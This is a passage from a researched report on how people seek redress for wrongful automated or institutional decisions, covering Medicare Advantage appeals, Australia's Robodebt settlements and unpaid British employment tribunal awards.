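A patient who wins her appeal gets the care, or the insurer's payment for it, but no compensation for the delay. The inspector general found that an initial denial delayed post-hospital care by five to six days on average. Many Medicare Advantage members pay a daily charge while they wait in a hospital bed, so a wrong denial can cost them money even if they win. The wait can also do lasting damage. Henry quotes the inspector general's finding that people with brain injuries who wait longer for rehabilitation tend to recover less well. The 380,000 reversals therefore include people who were treated too late to benefit fully.

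The UnitedHealth lawsuit could lead to payments, though not necessarily for these losses. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) describes one measure of damages as the amount members overpaid for their insurance, given the company's alleged misconduct. This measure could suit a class action, because the court would not have to work out how many days of care each patient should have had. But it would probably cover only a small part of the costs of a family that paid for a year of nursing. UnitedHealth wants to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally refuse to question prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs argue that it raised this defence too late.

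### Why so few people appeal

Cost cannot explain much of the gap here. Asking a Medicare Advantage insurer to reconsider is free, and traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility in 2023. If people refused such a stay reasoned as Nadia did when she dropped her £900 claim, nearly all of them would appeal, yet 82% of denials went unchallenged.

The best evidence on people's reasons for not appealing comes from a different group, younger adults with private insurance. The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* draws on a 2025 survey that included 4,589 of them. One in five said an insurer had refused to cover care a doctor had recommended for them or a family member in the past year. About half of those had challenged the decision. Many of the rest thought an appeal would make no difference, and others doubted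 they had the right to appeal or did not know whom to contact. In focus groups, people described being passed between the insurer and the doctor's office, and some paid the bill because they feared damage to their credit rating.

The belief that an appeal is futile was less mistaken for people in this survey than it would be in Medicare Advantage. Of those who challenged a refusal of prior authorization, 30% got the recommended care, a quarter got approval for something else, and a third remained without coverage. The 30% is well below the 80.7% success rate in Medicare Advantage. This gap would fit the idea that success falls as more people appeal, although the survey relies on respondents' memory and covers different insurance.

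For an older patient, lack of time may matter more than misunderstanding. Someone ready to leave the hospital needs a place to go within days, and may be too ill to appeal or have nobody to do it for her. The Medicare Rights Center describes the choice as finding another treatment, paying out of pocket, going without, or entering a daunting appeals system.

The independent second-stage review avoids this problem because it starts automatically. The inspector general has suggested that the prospect of this review makes Medicare Advantage insurers look more carefully at first appeals. KFF's 2025 figures are consistent with this. Insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in private plans under Medicaid, the program for people on low incomes, and 43% in plans from the federal insurance marketplace. Neither of the latter two has automatic review. But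 automatic review protects only patients who have already made a first appeal. The inspector general recommended that CMS collect data on individual requests and address the failures behind the high reversal rate. Neither step would depend on patients. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the inspector general's recommendations on nursing facilities.

### AI tools that write the appeal

Several services now use AI to draft appeals for patients. Axios' *RTP startup uses AI to fight health insurance denials* (2025) describes Counterforce Health, which is free for patients and clinics. PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals* reports that a rival, Claimable, charges $50 a case, covers 28 conditions and succeeds for about three in four users. CareYaya, which developed Counterforce, reports a success rate of over 70% in early testing. Both rates come from the companies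 themselves and have no comparison group. Neither is higher than the 80.7% that Medicare Advantage patients achieved in 2024, mostly without such tools, though the services' users probably have different insurers and are disputing different treatments.

The national figures show no effect so far. Patients appealed 7.5% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2019, 11.7% in 2023 and 11.5% in 2024. But 2024 was probably too early for an effect to appear, and the 2025 data, which might have shown one, do not include the share appealed.

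The evidence on the quality of the letters is better. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) had three commercial language models write letters requesting insurers' approval in 45 scenarios that doctors had checked. The letters scored above 97% on average against the study's criteria and contained no invented clinical facts. However, six categories of administrative content had to come from sources outside the models, which is a serious gap if insurers are right that many denials result from missing paperwork. The study did not test whether insurers would grant the requests.

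A drafting tool helps patients who have already decided to appeal, but it does little for those who think appeals are pointless or are too ill to start one. Clinics could make more difference by appealing every doubtful denial, so that patients don't have to decide whether to appeal. Axios reports that Wilmington Health, a clinic group, uses Counterforce to draft appeals for its patients.

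## Robodebt in Australia: tribunal reviews, an ombudsman and two group settlements

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, which became known as Robodebt, to tell hundreds of thousands of people on welfare that they owed it money. The government had no legal basis for these debts. As with American insurance denials, people received a notice from an organisation they could name, so few can have failed at the first step in the chain. Some took their cases to a tribunal, some complained to an ombudsman, and a group lawsuit eventually covered everyone who did not opt out.

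Australia's federal government claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These totals come from *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment approving the latest settlement. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) gives higher counts of 794,000 debts and 526,000 people, which come from the report of the Royal Commission, a public inquiry into the scheme in 2022 and 2023.

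### How an average became a debt

Centrelink, which pays government benefits, is supposed to work out a person's benefit for each fortnight from what she earned in that fortnight. Robodebt instead took her income from tax records, spread it evenly over the period the records covered and compared the result with the earnings she had reported. If the two differed, she had to explain why. If she couldn't, the government recorded a debt and took the money from her later benefits, her tax refund or her bank account.

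Suppose Daniel works in a café for half the year and has no job for the other half. While out of work, he correctly reports no earnings and gets a benefit of A$600 a fortnight. Under a simplified version of the rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above A$200 in a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
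| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit he received | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not claimed | A$200 |

Averaging makes it look as if Daniel received A$400 too much in each of the 13 fortnights without work, so he gets a demand for A$5,200. He owes nothing. The average is accurate only for people who earned the same amount all year, and Carney notes that the departments already held data showing that their clients did not. Someone who secretly earned A$1,000 every fortnight while claiming benefits would have the same annual total as Daniel, so officials could not use the tax record to tell them apart. Daniel would have to find his old payslips, perhaps from a café that has since closed.

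Robodebt involved no machine learning. Carney describes it as little more than an existing data-matching process with the human investigators removed, and thinks it a stretch even to call it automated decision-making. But people face much the same steps to overturn a decision whether a simple formula or a neural network produced it. Robodebt was in some ways an easy test of those steps, because the central mistake was the same in every case, anyone with the right payslips and a calculator could expose it, and the defendant could not go bankrupt. A machine-learning system might make different mistakes about different people, and the firm that sold it might close.

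Robodebt was also a hard test of complaint-driven enforcement because many of the people affected were poor or ill, and their opponent was a government that had counted on the savings. The scheme also raised about 20,000 debts a week, as many as officials had previously calculated by hand in a year.

### Tribunal wins that bound nobody else

People who disputed a debt first had to go through two internal reviews, one by the original decision-maker and one by an authorised review officer. They could then appeal for free to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which re-examined the facts and could replace the decision. But they could appeal only against a formal final decision, and Carney reports that the department routinely refused to issue one, or delayed it when people pressed.

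Carney calculates that only about 400 of the 794,000 debts, or one in 2,000, reached the tribunal. Nobody knows how many people asked for an internal review and stopped there, because officials had not labelled the Robodebt cases. For the Royal Commission, officials had to count even the tribunal cases by hand, searching the files for suspiciously steady runs of fortnightly earnings.

Some people had won at the tribunal by February 2017, and Carney counts around 210 rulings that found the method unlawful. If that count and the count of cases the tribunal received are both right, claimants won on this point in about half of the cases. Yet the government kept raising debts in the same way for more than two and a half years after those first wins.

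Each tribunal ruling settled only one claimant's case. The first-tier hearings were private and the reasons unpublished, so later claimants could not learn of earlier victories or cite them. The government could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, where the hearing and the ruling would have been public, but it appealed none of the 210 rulings. At an average of about A$4,000 a person, giving up those debts would have cost it less than A$1 million of the A$1.763 billion the scheme was claiming.

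According to Carney, the Royal Commission found that the Commonwealth deliberately did not appeal, because a public ruling could have brought down the scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes another of the Commission's findings, that neither of the two departments had a system for reviewing tribunal decisions or bringing significant ones to senior officials. Both findings may be true, but disorganisation alone would probably have produced at least one appeal in 210 losses. The judge who approved the first group settlement, in 2021, thought the Commonwealth could have avoided much of the hardship by either following the rulings or appealing them.

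The scheme ended only after it was challenged in court. In November 2019, lawyers filed a class action, and eight days later the Federal Court made an order in a separate case, *Amato v Commonwealth*, that Amato's debt was unlawful. Like the tribunal claimants, Amato was one person challenging a debt, but a court's public ruling on a point of law was much harder for the government to contain. Carney worries that a future system could be badly wrong without breaking any law, which might leave a court with no grounds to stop it.

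Parliament has since tried to make one person's successful appeal help others with the same problem. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal in October 2024, can publish anonymised reasons for its decisions. Its president must tell ministers about systemic problems, and when the president refers one to an agency, the agency has three months to report what it has done about it. The first referral concerned a 2024 ruling on how officials had allocated people's earnings to fortnights. Officials suspended recovery of the affected debts, but the Department of Social Services then announced that it would review them under its own interpretation of the law, not the tribunal's. The advisory council that received the referral declined to hold an inquiry. None of these reforms increases the number of people who appeal.

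### An ombudsman with private doubts

The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates complaints about federal agencies and can examine a whole scheme, so one complaint could in principle lead to a correction for everyone. By the start of 2017, a social media campaign, #NotMyDebt, was publicising false debts. The Royal Commission later judged that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality became apparent at that time.

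The ombudsman's office held two inquiries into Robodebt and published its first report in 2017. Neither inquiry revealed that the scheme was unlawful, partly because officials had misled the office. According to Beach, the Royal Commission found that an ombudsman's report on the scheme had been obtained by deception involving the Department of Social Services. Lawyers inside that department had raised doubts about averaging in late 2014, before the scheme began, and ministers had received advice in February 2015 that it would need a change in the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet left out both averaging and the legal risk.

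The ombudsman's office also had its own doubts about whether the scheme was legal but left them out of its reports. The Royal Commission blamed a culture of what Carney calls "keeping in with government", and found that the ombudsman had strong powers it did not use. An investigation like this can leave complainants worse off than none, because officials can point to it when the next person complains.

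Groves (2025), in *The Ombudsman and Robodebt*, agrees that the office deserved strong criticism but defends it in part. Groves asks whether its most disputed decision, not to publicly question the scheme's legal basis, was a mistake it was entitled to make. This defence has some merit, because ombudsmen recommend and courts decide what the law is, and an office that publicly doubted a major government programme and turned out to be wrong would have lost some authority. But the office could have reported that the legal question was open and urged the government to get a court's answer, since a person with a A$5,200 debt was in no position to find the departments' legal advice herself.

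The ombudsman's office has since been more willing to raise legal problems in public. In 2023 it published two reports on the method of allocating earnings that the tribunal later rejected. A 2025 law requires agency heads and their staff to assist the ombudsman's investigations and gives the office wider access to their records. Carney doubts that this will be enough, because the office did not use the powers it already had.

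### Refunds and a first settlement

Six people led the class action, including Katherine Prygodicz, whom the government had twice pursued for more than A$14,000. Australian law treats everybody in the affected group as a member unless they opt out, so the other people with Robodebts did not need to find a lawyer, pay a fee or even know about the case. In the Workday lawsuit over age discrimination, by contrast, each applicant had to sign up.

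Services Australia, which now runs Centrelink, reports in *Robodebt class action settlement* that the government paid most of the refunds in late 2020. That year, the Commonwealth and the people suing it settled for A$112 million on the eve of the trial. LawFuel's *RoboDebt Class Action Settles At Court Door For $112 Million* reports that the Commonwealth also agreed to drop about A$398 million in invalid debts that it was still claiming. The A$112 million was roughly the interest that people could have earned on the money they had repaid, and did not cover distress or illness.

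Services Australia sorted the group members into categories itself, with an outside assurer checking a sample, and in September 2022 it paid most of those eligible directly into their bank accounts. According to Services Australia (2022), three-quarters of the payments were A$300 or less and 44% were A$100 or less. About one person in 90 received less than A$1, and only 5% received more than A$1,000.

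These refunds and payments still reached far more people than the tribunal did, because the government knew whom it had charged and how much it had collected. Regulators sometimes order firms to contact their customers for the same reason. A company that sells screening software often could not do this, since it may have no record of which rejections were mistakes.

### A second settlement worth four times as much

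The Royal Commission published thousands of documents that the lawyers in the class action had never seen. In September 2024, two group members, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, used them to seek an appeal against the first settlement. They wanted to bring a new claim of misfeasance in public office, which applies when officials knowingly or recklessly act beyond their powers and cause harm. The case settled after mediation in July 2025, and the Federal Court approved the terms on 23 June 2026. The Commonwealth will pay up to A$475 million in compensation on top of the A$112 million from the first settlement. Group members would probably not have received this money without the public inquiry, which no complainant had the power to order.

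People who had money collected that they did not owe can take A$1,750 without proving any further loss. Those who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can receive A$1,000 if they show that the false debt caused them some other loss. Either group can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$20,000 for distress and similar harm following a financial loss, and up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. Some people died by suicide after receiving Robodebt notices, and the settlement also covers people close to them who became ill as a result.

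This time, people had to register. In November 2025 the government sent notices by post, email, text message or its online inbox, depending on how each person normally received letters. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* warned that anyone who had not registered by 6 March 2026 could not claim, but that the settlement might still affect their legal rights. People who neither registered nor opted out would lose the right to sue over Robodebt without receiving any compensation.

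About 116,000 people had registered by the deadline. The court later admitted late registrations up to 15 May and reinstated 531 people who had opted out. The final number was about 125,000, according to SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*. Beach gives a registration rate of 34.4% but doesn't give the number of people who could have registered. Dividing the two registration counts by that rate implies that between 337,000 and 363,000 people could have registered, which is fewer than the judgment's count of people with unlawful debts.

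| Who counts as eligible | Number of people | Share registered (of 125,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Group implied by the court's 34.4% rate | 337,000 to 363,000 | 34% to 37% |
| People with unlawful debts, according to Beach | 433,000 | 29% |
| People with false debts, according to Carney | 526,000 | 24% |

The 29% is the best estimate to compare with the overall compensation rate, because it covers everyone the judge found the government had wronged. But some of the 125,000 will probably get nothing, because people whose debts were based on income details they supplied themselves belonged to the group but cannot claim.

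Independent lawyers appointed by the court to test the settlement thought the 29% registration rate was not a clear sign of either approval or discontent. Beach agreed, calling it neither impressive nor troubling. Years of publicity should have raised the rate, but many group members struggle with official processes. The rate is far higher than the one debt in 2,000 that reached a tribunal, but it looks much worse beside the first settlement, in which the agency did most of the work. Services Australia's pages describe the people paid in 2022 as "eligible, registered" members, so some of them may have had to do something themselves. But one objector told the court that people had not needed to register for that settlement, and Beach acknowledged that the earlier judge had viewed the need for registration differently.

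### Who gains when people don't register?

Beach justified registration by the complexity of the new settlement. This is a good reason for people who have to prove an illness or a lost job, but a weaker one for people entitled to A$1,750 with no further evidence. The Commonwealth has to give the administrator data showing which category each person belongs to, and it had already paid most eligible members through their bank accounts in 2022. Some bank details will have changed since then, but the government could have asked only the people affected to register and paid the rest directly.

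The size of the fund may be another explanation. After deductions, about A$440 million is left for group members. If all 433,000 people had come forward, a payment of A$1,000 each would have used almost all of it, leaving very little for those who became seriously ill. The notice gave only ranges for the fixed payments, A$750 to A$1,750 and A$350 to A$1,000, and after registration closed the court approved the top of both. With 125,000 people, fixed payments would cost at most A$219 million even if everybody chose the larger one. The low turnout therefore allowed higher payments to those who registered, in effect at the expense of people who missed the notice or could not face another letter about Robodebt, whether or not the negotiators intended this.

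Any money left at the end goes back to the Commonwealth, so the defendant has a reason to prefer that fewer people claim. It is unclear how much will be left. Beach thought most people would probably choose fixed payments, and the evidence suggested the fund would cover individual claims at close to their full assessed value.

### Payments, delay and cost

There was no sign by early December 2026 that the new payments had begun. Services Australia's page *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated on 21 October, still described them as payments that Gordon Legal, the law firm running the scheme, expected to make. Gordon Legal planned to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and to start paying individual assessments in mid-2028. The court had heard in June that all the fixed payments would be made by February.

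Group members with debts from the scheme's first months will therefore have waited more than 11 years for A$1,750, or about 13 for an assessed sum. The class action accounts for seven of those years. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* states that such payments would normally be subject to tax, income tests and government recovery schemes. Without an exemption, people on welfare could have lost part of their benefits because they received compensation for a false welfare debt. Parliament removed that risk in September 2026. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records that a bill on the settlement payments passed a week after its introduction, though the exemption from income tax needs further legislation.

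Lawyers, administrators and a funder could receive up to A$108.5 million, about a fifth of the A$548.5 million settlement. The Commonwealth pays A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration on top of the compensation, so these payments don't reduce what people receive. Administration alone could cost A$480 per registered person, over a quarter of the larger fixed payment. A simpler scheme that paid people from existing records would presumably have cost much less, but it could not have assessed individual harm.

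The remaining A$35 million comes out of the compensation and goes to Omni Bridgeway, a company that pays for lawsuits in return for a share of the proceeds. It had asked for 15%, or A$71.25 million, and argued that no other funder would have taken the case. Beach accepted that argument but thought the sum was out of proportion to the risk. Omni Bridgeway had initially committed only about A$2.3 million, plus the other side's costs if the case failed, and much of its spending came after the mediation succeeded. The A$35 million is still a little over five times what it spent, including insurance. Caulfield (2026), in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, reports that the company is challenging the cut. If it wins the full amount, the fixed payments should be safe, but people with individual claims would have A$36 million less to share.

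Funders need a large potential payout to justify this kind of spending. Omni Bridgeway spent over A$6 million reopening a case against a solvent government with hundreds of millions at stake. No funder would spend that much to recover the £2 million lost by the 50,000 overcharged customers in the earlier example, even if a group claim could cover all of them without anyone having to sign up.

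## Employment tribunals in Great Britain: the queue and the unpaid awards

People who won Robodebt cases could rely on the Australian government being able to pay, but British workers who win against their employers may not get their money, because employers can go bust, disappear or refuse to pay. Employment tribunals hear most disputes about dismissal, pay and discrimination at work in England, Wales and Scotland. They are useful here because the government surveyed people who had won and asked whether they had been paid, which few complaint schemes have done. The survey dates from 2013, when few employers used AI to manage staff.

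### What a tribunal claim involves

Suppose a restaurant's rota software rounds down staff hours, and one waitress loses £2,600. As long as her pay stays above the minimum wage, no public body will recover the money for her. She has to contact Acas, a public body that tries to settle workplace disputes without a hearing. If that fails, she can file a tribunal claim, normally within three months of the underpayment. If the restaurant does not respond, a judge can issue a default judgment in her favour without a hearing. Otherwise the two sides exchange documents and a judge hears the case. If she wins, the tribunal orders the restaurant to pay but does not collect the money.

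A warehouse worker sacked because software ranked him as too slow would follow the same steps, as would a disabled employee whose shifts a program had cut. The law on dismissal, pay and discrimination applies whether a manager or a program made the decision. These workers would claim against their employer, so they would not have to find out who built the software, unlike Nadia, who had to when the letting agent turned her down. They might still struggle to show why the software ranked them low or cut their shifts, because the employer holds the records.

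Unfair dismissal made up 23% of the complaints that tribunals received in the first three months of 2026, disability discrimination 16% and unauthorised deductions from wages 13%. Software that ranks, schedules and pays staff is likely to lead to complaints of all three kinds. The official statistics sort complaints by legal ground, so they don't show how many concern software.

### A queue of 70,000 claims

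At the end of June 2026, 70,000 single claims were open, 51% more than a year earlier and the highest number on record, according to the Ministry of Justice's latest *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (September 2026). One person brings a single claim, while two or more people bring a multiple claim (Hornsey and Larter, 2026, *Employment tribunals*). The total of 537,000 open claims exaggerates the tribunals' workload because 467,000 of them are multiple claims, which belong to about 7,600 lead cases, an average of roughly 60 each. One ruling or settlement can close thousands of these claims, as happened between November 2023 and March 2024, after Glasgow City Council settled a mass dispute over equal pay. The total can also include claims that nobody is pursuing. In December 2021, tribunals formally closed 48,000 claims against British Airways that the claimants had withdrawn over several years.

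Multiple claims suit software errors that affect many staff in the same way, but each worker has to join, as in the Workday lawsuit.

The number of single claims is a better guide to how long one person might wait. In the year to March 2026, the Ministry of Justice recorded 50,000 new single claims and 26,000 closed ones. Between April and June tribunals received 14,000 and closed 6,100. If nobody filed another claim and tribunals kept working at that pace, clearing the queue would take nearly three years:

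**70,000 open claims ÷ 6,100 closed per quarter ≈ 11.5 quarters**

The ministry thinks the count of open claims may be about 3% too high, but correcting that would shorten the wait by only about a month. Tribunals would have to close more than twice as many claims as they do now just to stop the queue growing.

The waitress's own wait may not be three years, because tribunals do not take claims strictly in order, and a claim also counts as closed when the two sides settle or the worker gives up. A short wage dispute takes less of a judge's time than a discrimination case with a dozen witnesses. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Revealed*, a 2025 investigation into unpaid awards, mentions waits of 18 months or more for a hearing. Solicitor News' *Employment tribunal cases rise sharply as backlog reaches 531,000* reports that the average case took longer in 2025/26 than the year before.

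The queue has grown partly because more people are claiming and partly because tribunals are closing fewer cases. BCLP's *Record backlog at the Employment Tribunal in England and Wales* (2026) reports that the number of closed cases fell by almost 20% in the year to January. The Employment Rights Act 2025 will probably add to the pressure, because it provides for extending the time limit for claims from three months to six, according to Mondaq's *UK Employment Rights Act 2025 enforcement and the Fair Work Agency*. The extension should particularly help people harmed by software, who may take months to find out what happened. But unless tribunals can also hear more cases, it will lengthen a queue that is already too long.

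A long wait also makes it less likely that a winner gets paid. A restaurant that could easily have paid £2,600 when the waitress filed her claim may have closed by the time a judge rules.

### How many winners get paid

IFF Research's *Payment of Tribunal Awards* (2013), commissioned by the government, reports a telephone survey of 1,200 people who had won money at a tribunal between September 2011 and November 2012. The response rate was 81%, which is high for a survey of this kind. The median award was £2,600. Employers or the government had paid 49% of the winners in full and 16% in part, and 35% had received nothing. In total, 64% had received at least part of their award (the two shares add up to 65% because of rounding).

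Nadia's £900 claim was barely worth bringing in the earlier example, which assumed an 80% chance of being paid if she won. At 64%, the claim would be worth 0.6 × £900 × 0.64 = £346, less than the £370 it would cost her. Even £346 is too high, because the calculation treats part payments as full ones.

The average hides large differences between groups of winners:

| Group of winners | Paid in full or in part |
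|---|---|
| Employer with 250 or more staff | 85% |
| Employer with fewer than 10 staff | 62% |
| More than five years in the job | 82% |
| A year or less in the job | 43% |
| Claim involving redundancy | 80% |
| Claim involving wages | 56% |
| All winners | 64% |

A worker sacked by a supermarket chain on its software's advice would therefore have a good chance of collecting an award. Big employers seem more likely to use such software, so awards in claims about it might be paid more often than average. But small firms also buy rota and payroll programs, and a waitress with a year's service and a wages claim is in the groups that fared worst. About two-thirds of winners had claimed against employers with fewer than 50 staff.

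IFF Research divided the winning claimants into 17 groups. The group least likely to be paid had claimed wages after less than a year in the job and won £2,000 or more by default judgment. Three-quarters of them received nothing. An employer that doesn't answer the claim is unlikely to pay the award, so a default judgment, though easy to win, can be the hardest to collect.

Among claimants who got nothing or whose instalments had stopped, 37% said the employer had become insolvent or stopped trading, 29% said it had refused to pay, and 17% said they could not find it. More than half of those who blamed insolvency believed the business was trading again, perhaps under another name. Those who believed this made up 7% of all winners, though IFF Research relied solely on their accounts.

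The 64% probably overstates how often employers pay. Government funds covered about two-thirds of the redundancy claims, because many of those employers had collapsed. The survey also leaves out people who never claimed because they could see that the employer had no money. One adviser told the Bureau that he checks a company's accounts and turns down even strong cases if he suspects it can't pay.

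Nobody knows whether payment has improved since 2013. Justice minister Sackman (2026) told Parliament in April, in the written answer *Employment Tribunals Service*, that the Ministry of Justice does not collect data on whether employers pay awards. The ministry has also suspended its annual figures on compensation while it moves records to a new computer system. Sackman promised new data on payments from the Survey of Employment Tribunal Applications, which is due to take place later in 2026. The government has run this survey since 1987, and the 2013 round involved almost 4,000 interviews.

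### Going back to court to collect

A winner whose employer does not pay has to start again with a different set of forms. In England and Wales she can ask a county court to send bailiffs, or use a fast-track scheme that sends a High Court enforcement officer. In 2013 these routes cost £40 and £60. In Scotland she needs an official extract of the judgment and then hires a sheriff officer. Courts can also reach an employer's money and property in other ways, which the law firm Brachers lists for creditors in general. Each has a weakness:

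| Way to collect | How it works | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Bailiff, enforcement officer or sheriff officer | Demands payment and can seize goods | The firm has moved, or the goods belong to another company |
| Third-party debt order | Takes money from the firm's bank account | The account is empty, or the worker lacks its details |
| Charging order | Secures the debt against property | The firm rents its premises |
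| Insolvency petition, for company debts over £750 | Asks a court to wind the company up | The worker becomes one unsecured creditor among many |
| Redundancy Payments Service | Pays some wages and redundancy money from government funds | The award is for discrimination, or the firm never formally became insolvent |

In the 2013 survey, about half of the people who tried enforcement got at least some money. The share was 59% for those who went to a county court, 50% for those who used the fast track and 47% in Scotland, but these differences were not statistically significant. Only 46% of the people who needed enforcement tried it. In England and Wales, the most common reason for not trying was not knowing that it was possible (24%), followed by the hassle (19%) and the expense (15%). The expense put off 41% of those with awards under £500.

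The government launched the fast track in 2010 to make enforcement easier and also sent winners information about their options. Neither seems to have made much difference. In both 2008 and 2013, 48% of unpaid winners in England and Wales took enforcement action. The fast track mostly attracted people who would otherwise have gone to the county court themselves.

Use of the fast track may have fallen sharply since the 2013 survey, in which a third of the unpaid winners in England and Wales said they had used it. That works out at roughly 700 people in 15 months. The Ministry of Justice told the Bureau that it had received 189 requests between 2019 and 2024 and did not know how many had produced any money. Both numbers are unlikely to be right, as some survey respondents may have confused the fast track with the county court, or the ministry's count may be incomplete.

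The Bureau's examples show how easily an employer can frustrate an enforcement officer. One adviser in London had repeatedly sent officers to restaurants where someone, often a director of the old company, produced papers showing that a different business now rented the premises. An officer sent to collect £35,000 from a consultancy found that it had emptied its business account. Other companies gave their accountant's office as their address. The advisers' network that the Bureau interviewed thought it harder to get money from people who had taken steps to avoid paying than from people who just didn't want to pay.

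If an employer enters a formal insolvency process, the government's Redundancy Payments Service can cover some unpaid wages, holiday pay, notice pay and redundancy pay, up to legal limits. It does not cover most awards for discrimination, whistleblowing or unfair dismissal. If their employers entered such a process, the waitress might therefore get some of her £2,600, but the warehouse worker whom the software ranked as too slow would probably get little or none of his compensation.

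Nadine Fallone won nearly £65,000 at a tribunal in June 2024 and received nothing. Her case did not involve AI. An events venue in south London had sacked her after she reported drug use and safety breaches. The company did not reply to a letter requesting payment. In August she applied to the government's penalty scheme, and a few days later the company went into administration, a formal insolvency process, with debts of nearly £5 million. The director told the Bureau that the company could not pay because the local council had pulled out of buying it. Before the hearing, the company had offered her £6,000 to settle, and she had offered to accept £15,000. She would have been better off if she had taken the £6,000 and the company had paid it.

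The director owed her nothing personally, because a company's debts belong to the company. *Employment tribunal awards enforcement* (2015), a post on a government blog, notes that the authorities may disqualify directors who move assets into a new company to avoid paying awards. Disqualification stops them from running companies but does not pay the worker. Andy McDonald, who led Labour's employment policy in opposition, proposed making directors personally liable for unpaid awards, but the party dropped the idea. Lawyers told the Bureau that personal liability would be controversial because limited liability is one reason people set up companies.

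In response to the 2013 survey, ministers considered letting judges demand deposits from employers that looked unlikely to pay, according to HRreview's *A third of Employment Tribunal awards are never paid*. A deposit made while the employer still had money might have protected someone like Fallone. In 2016 the government chose to fine employers instead.

### Fines that employers don't pay

Under the current rules in the Fair Work Agency's *Employment tribunal* guidance, a worker can apply to the penalty scheme for free once 42 days have passed since the tribunal sent out its judgment. The agency may then send the employer a warning notice. If the employer does not respond within 28 days, the agency may fine it half of the unpaid award, with a minimum of £100 and a maximum of £5,000. The agency can also publish the employer's name. The fine goes to the government, and the agency does not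 collect the award.

More than 7,000 workers had used the scheme by 2025, according to figures the Bureau obtained through freedom of information requests. Three-quarters of them did not get their money. The workers had asked for help with awards and settlements worth more than £46 million, of which nearly £36 million was still unpaid. The Law Gazette reports that the government had issued over 4,800 penalties worth £9.6 million, and that employers had paid 109 of them (about 2%), worth £95,000 (about 1% of the total value).

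The three-quarters is a share of the awards taken to the scheme, not of all awards. Workers apply only after their employer has failed to pay, so the figure leaves out everyone whose employer paid promptly. The Bureau's result is compatible with the much lower rate of non-payment in the 2013 survey. In that survey, 53 of every 100 winners received something without enforcement. If the other 47 had all used a scheme that worked for a quarter of them, another 12 would have been paid, bringing the total to 65, close to the survey's 64.

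The quarter who got paid don't show how well the scheme works either, because some of their employers might have paid anyway. In October 2025 a member of Parliament asked how many users had received their awards in full or in part. *Employment Tribunals Service* (Dearden, 2025), a business minister's written reply, gave no figures. In November Dearden also said that the government had not assessed whether tribunal penalties deter large employers from breaking the law again.

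The size of the fine suggests why many employers might ignore it. If the restaurant pays the waitress at once, it loses £2,600. If it ignores her, the worst likely result is that it later has to pay the £2,600 and a £1,300 fine. Ignoring her is cheaper on average unless

**chance of having to pay × £3,900 > £2,600**

so the chance has to be above 67%. Only about a quarter of the scheme's users got their money, and hardly any employers paid the fine. The £5,000 cap makes the sum worse for large awards. With an award of £65,000, ignoring it is cheaper unless the chance of having to pay is above 93%. The calculation leaves out interest, legal costs and bad publicity, which matter more to a supermarket chain than to a company that its owner plans to close. And it applies only to employers that can pay, since a bigger fine would not get money out of an empty company.

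### The Fair Work Agency

The Fair Work Agency took over the penalty scheme when it opened on 7 April 2026. It combines several bodies that enforced the minimum wage, the rules for employment agencies and the licensing of gangmasters, who supply workers to farms and food businesses. It can start investigations itself, enter workplaces, fine employers and order them to repay some kinds of underpaid wages. For these rights, enforcement by the agency replaces the tribunal's complaint, hearing and award, so workers don't have to join the queue.

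Its remit is still narrow, but it will take on holiday pay and sick pay from April 2027. *Labour Market Outlook Q1 2026*, a report by the Resolution Foundation think tank (Slaughter, 2026), estimates that as many as 2.2 million jobs come with no paid holiday, although the law requires it. At present workers have to take these cases to a tribunal themselves.

A wider power, not yet in force, will let the agency bring tribunal claims on workers' behalf and provide or arrange legal help, according to the employment law firm Littler. This could help people who are afraid of their employer or can't spare the time. It could also matter a good deal for people harmed by software, because the agency could take up a case for many people with the same problem. But its claims would presumably join the same queue, and an award against an insolvent company would be worth no more than Fallone's.

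Slaughter doubts that the agency has enough staff. The International Labour Organization recommends one labour inspector for every 10,000 workers, and in 2024 the United Kingdom had one for every 24,000. In 2024/25, inspectors identified 25,200 workers on less than the minimum wage, about 6% of the number Slaughter thinks were underpaid. An employer caught underpaying staff has to repay them and can be fined up to twice the sum, so it can lose up to three times what it saved. Underpaying therefore loses money on average only if the chance of being caught is above one in three, and Slaughter estimates the chance at no more than 13%. Slaughter's earlier proposal to raise the fine to four times the arrears would lower the threshold to one in five, still above the estimate.

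Migrant workers also have a reason not to complain to the agency, since it may share their details with immigration officials. Dukes and Whyte (2026) argue in *Fair Work Agency*, a report for the Institute of Employment Rights, that the agency will fail like earlier watchdogs unless workers and unions are fully involved.

The agency's early results are small. *The cost of workplace conflict*, a page on a payroll website, reports that the agency recovered £59,000 for five agency workers who had complained, and more than £100,000 in unpaid mileage in a separate case. The agency has also published its first list of employers that broke minimum wage law. Its first conviction, according to the consultancy Peninsula, was under gangmaster licensing law. None of these cases concerns an unpaid tribunal award. The government calls 2026/27 a transitional year, and the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026)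 does not expect the first statutory annual report until after the 2027/28 financial year, so it may not be clear until 2028 whether the penalty scheme has improved.

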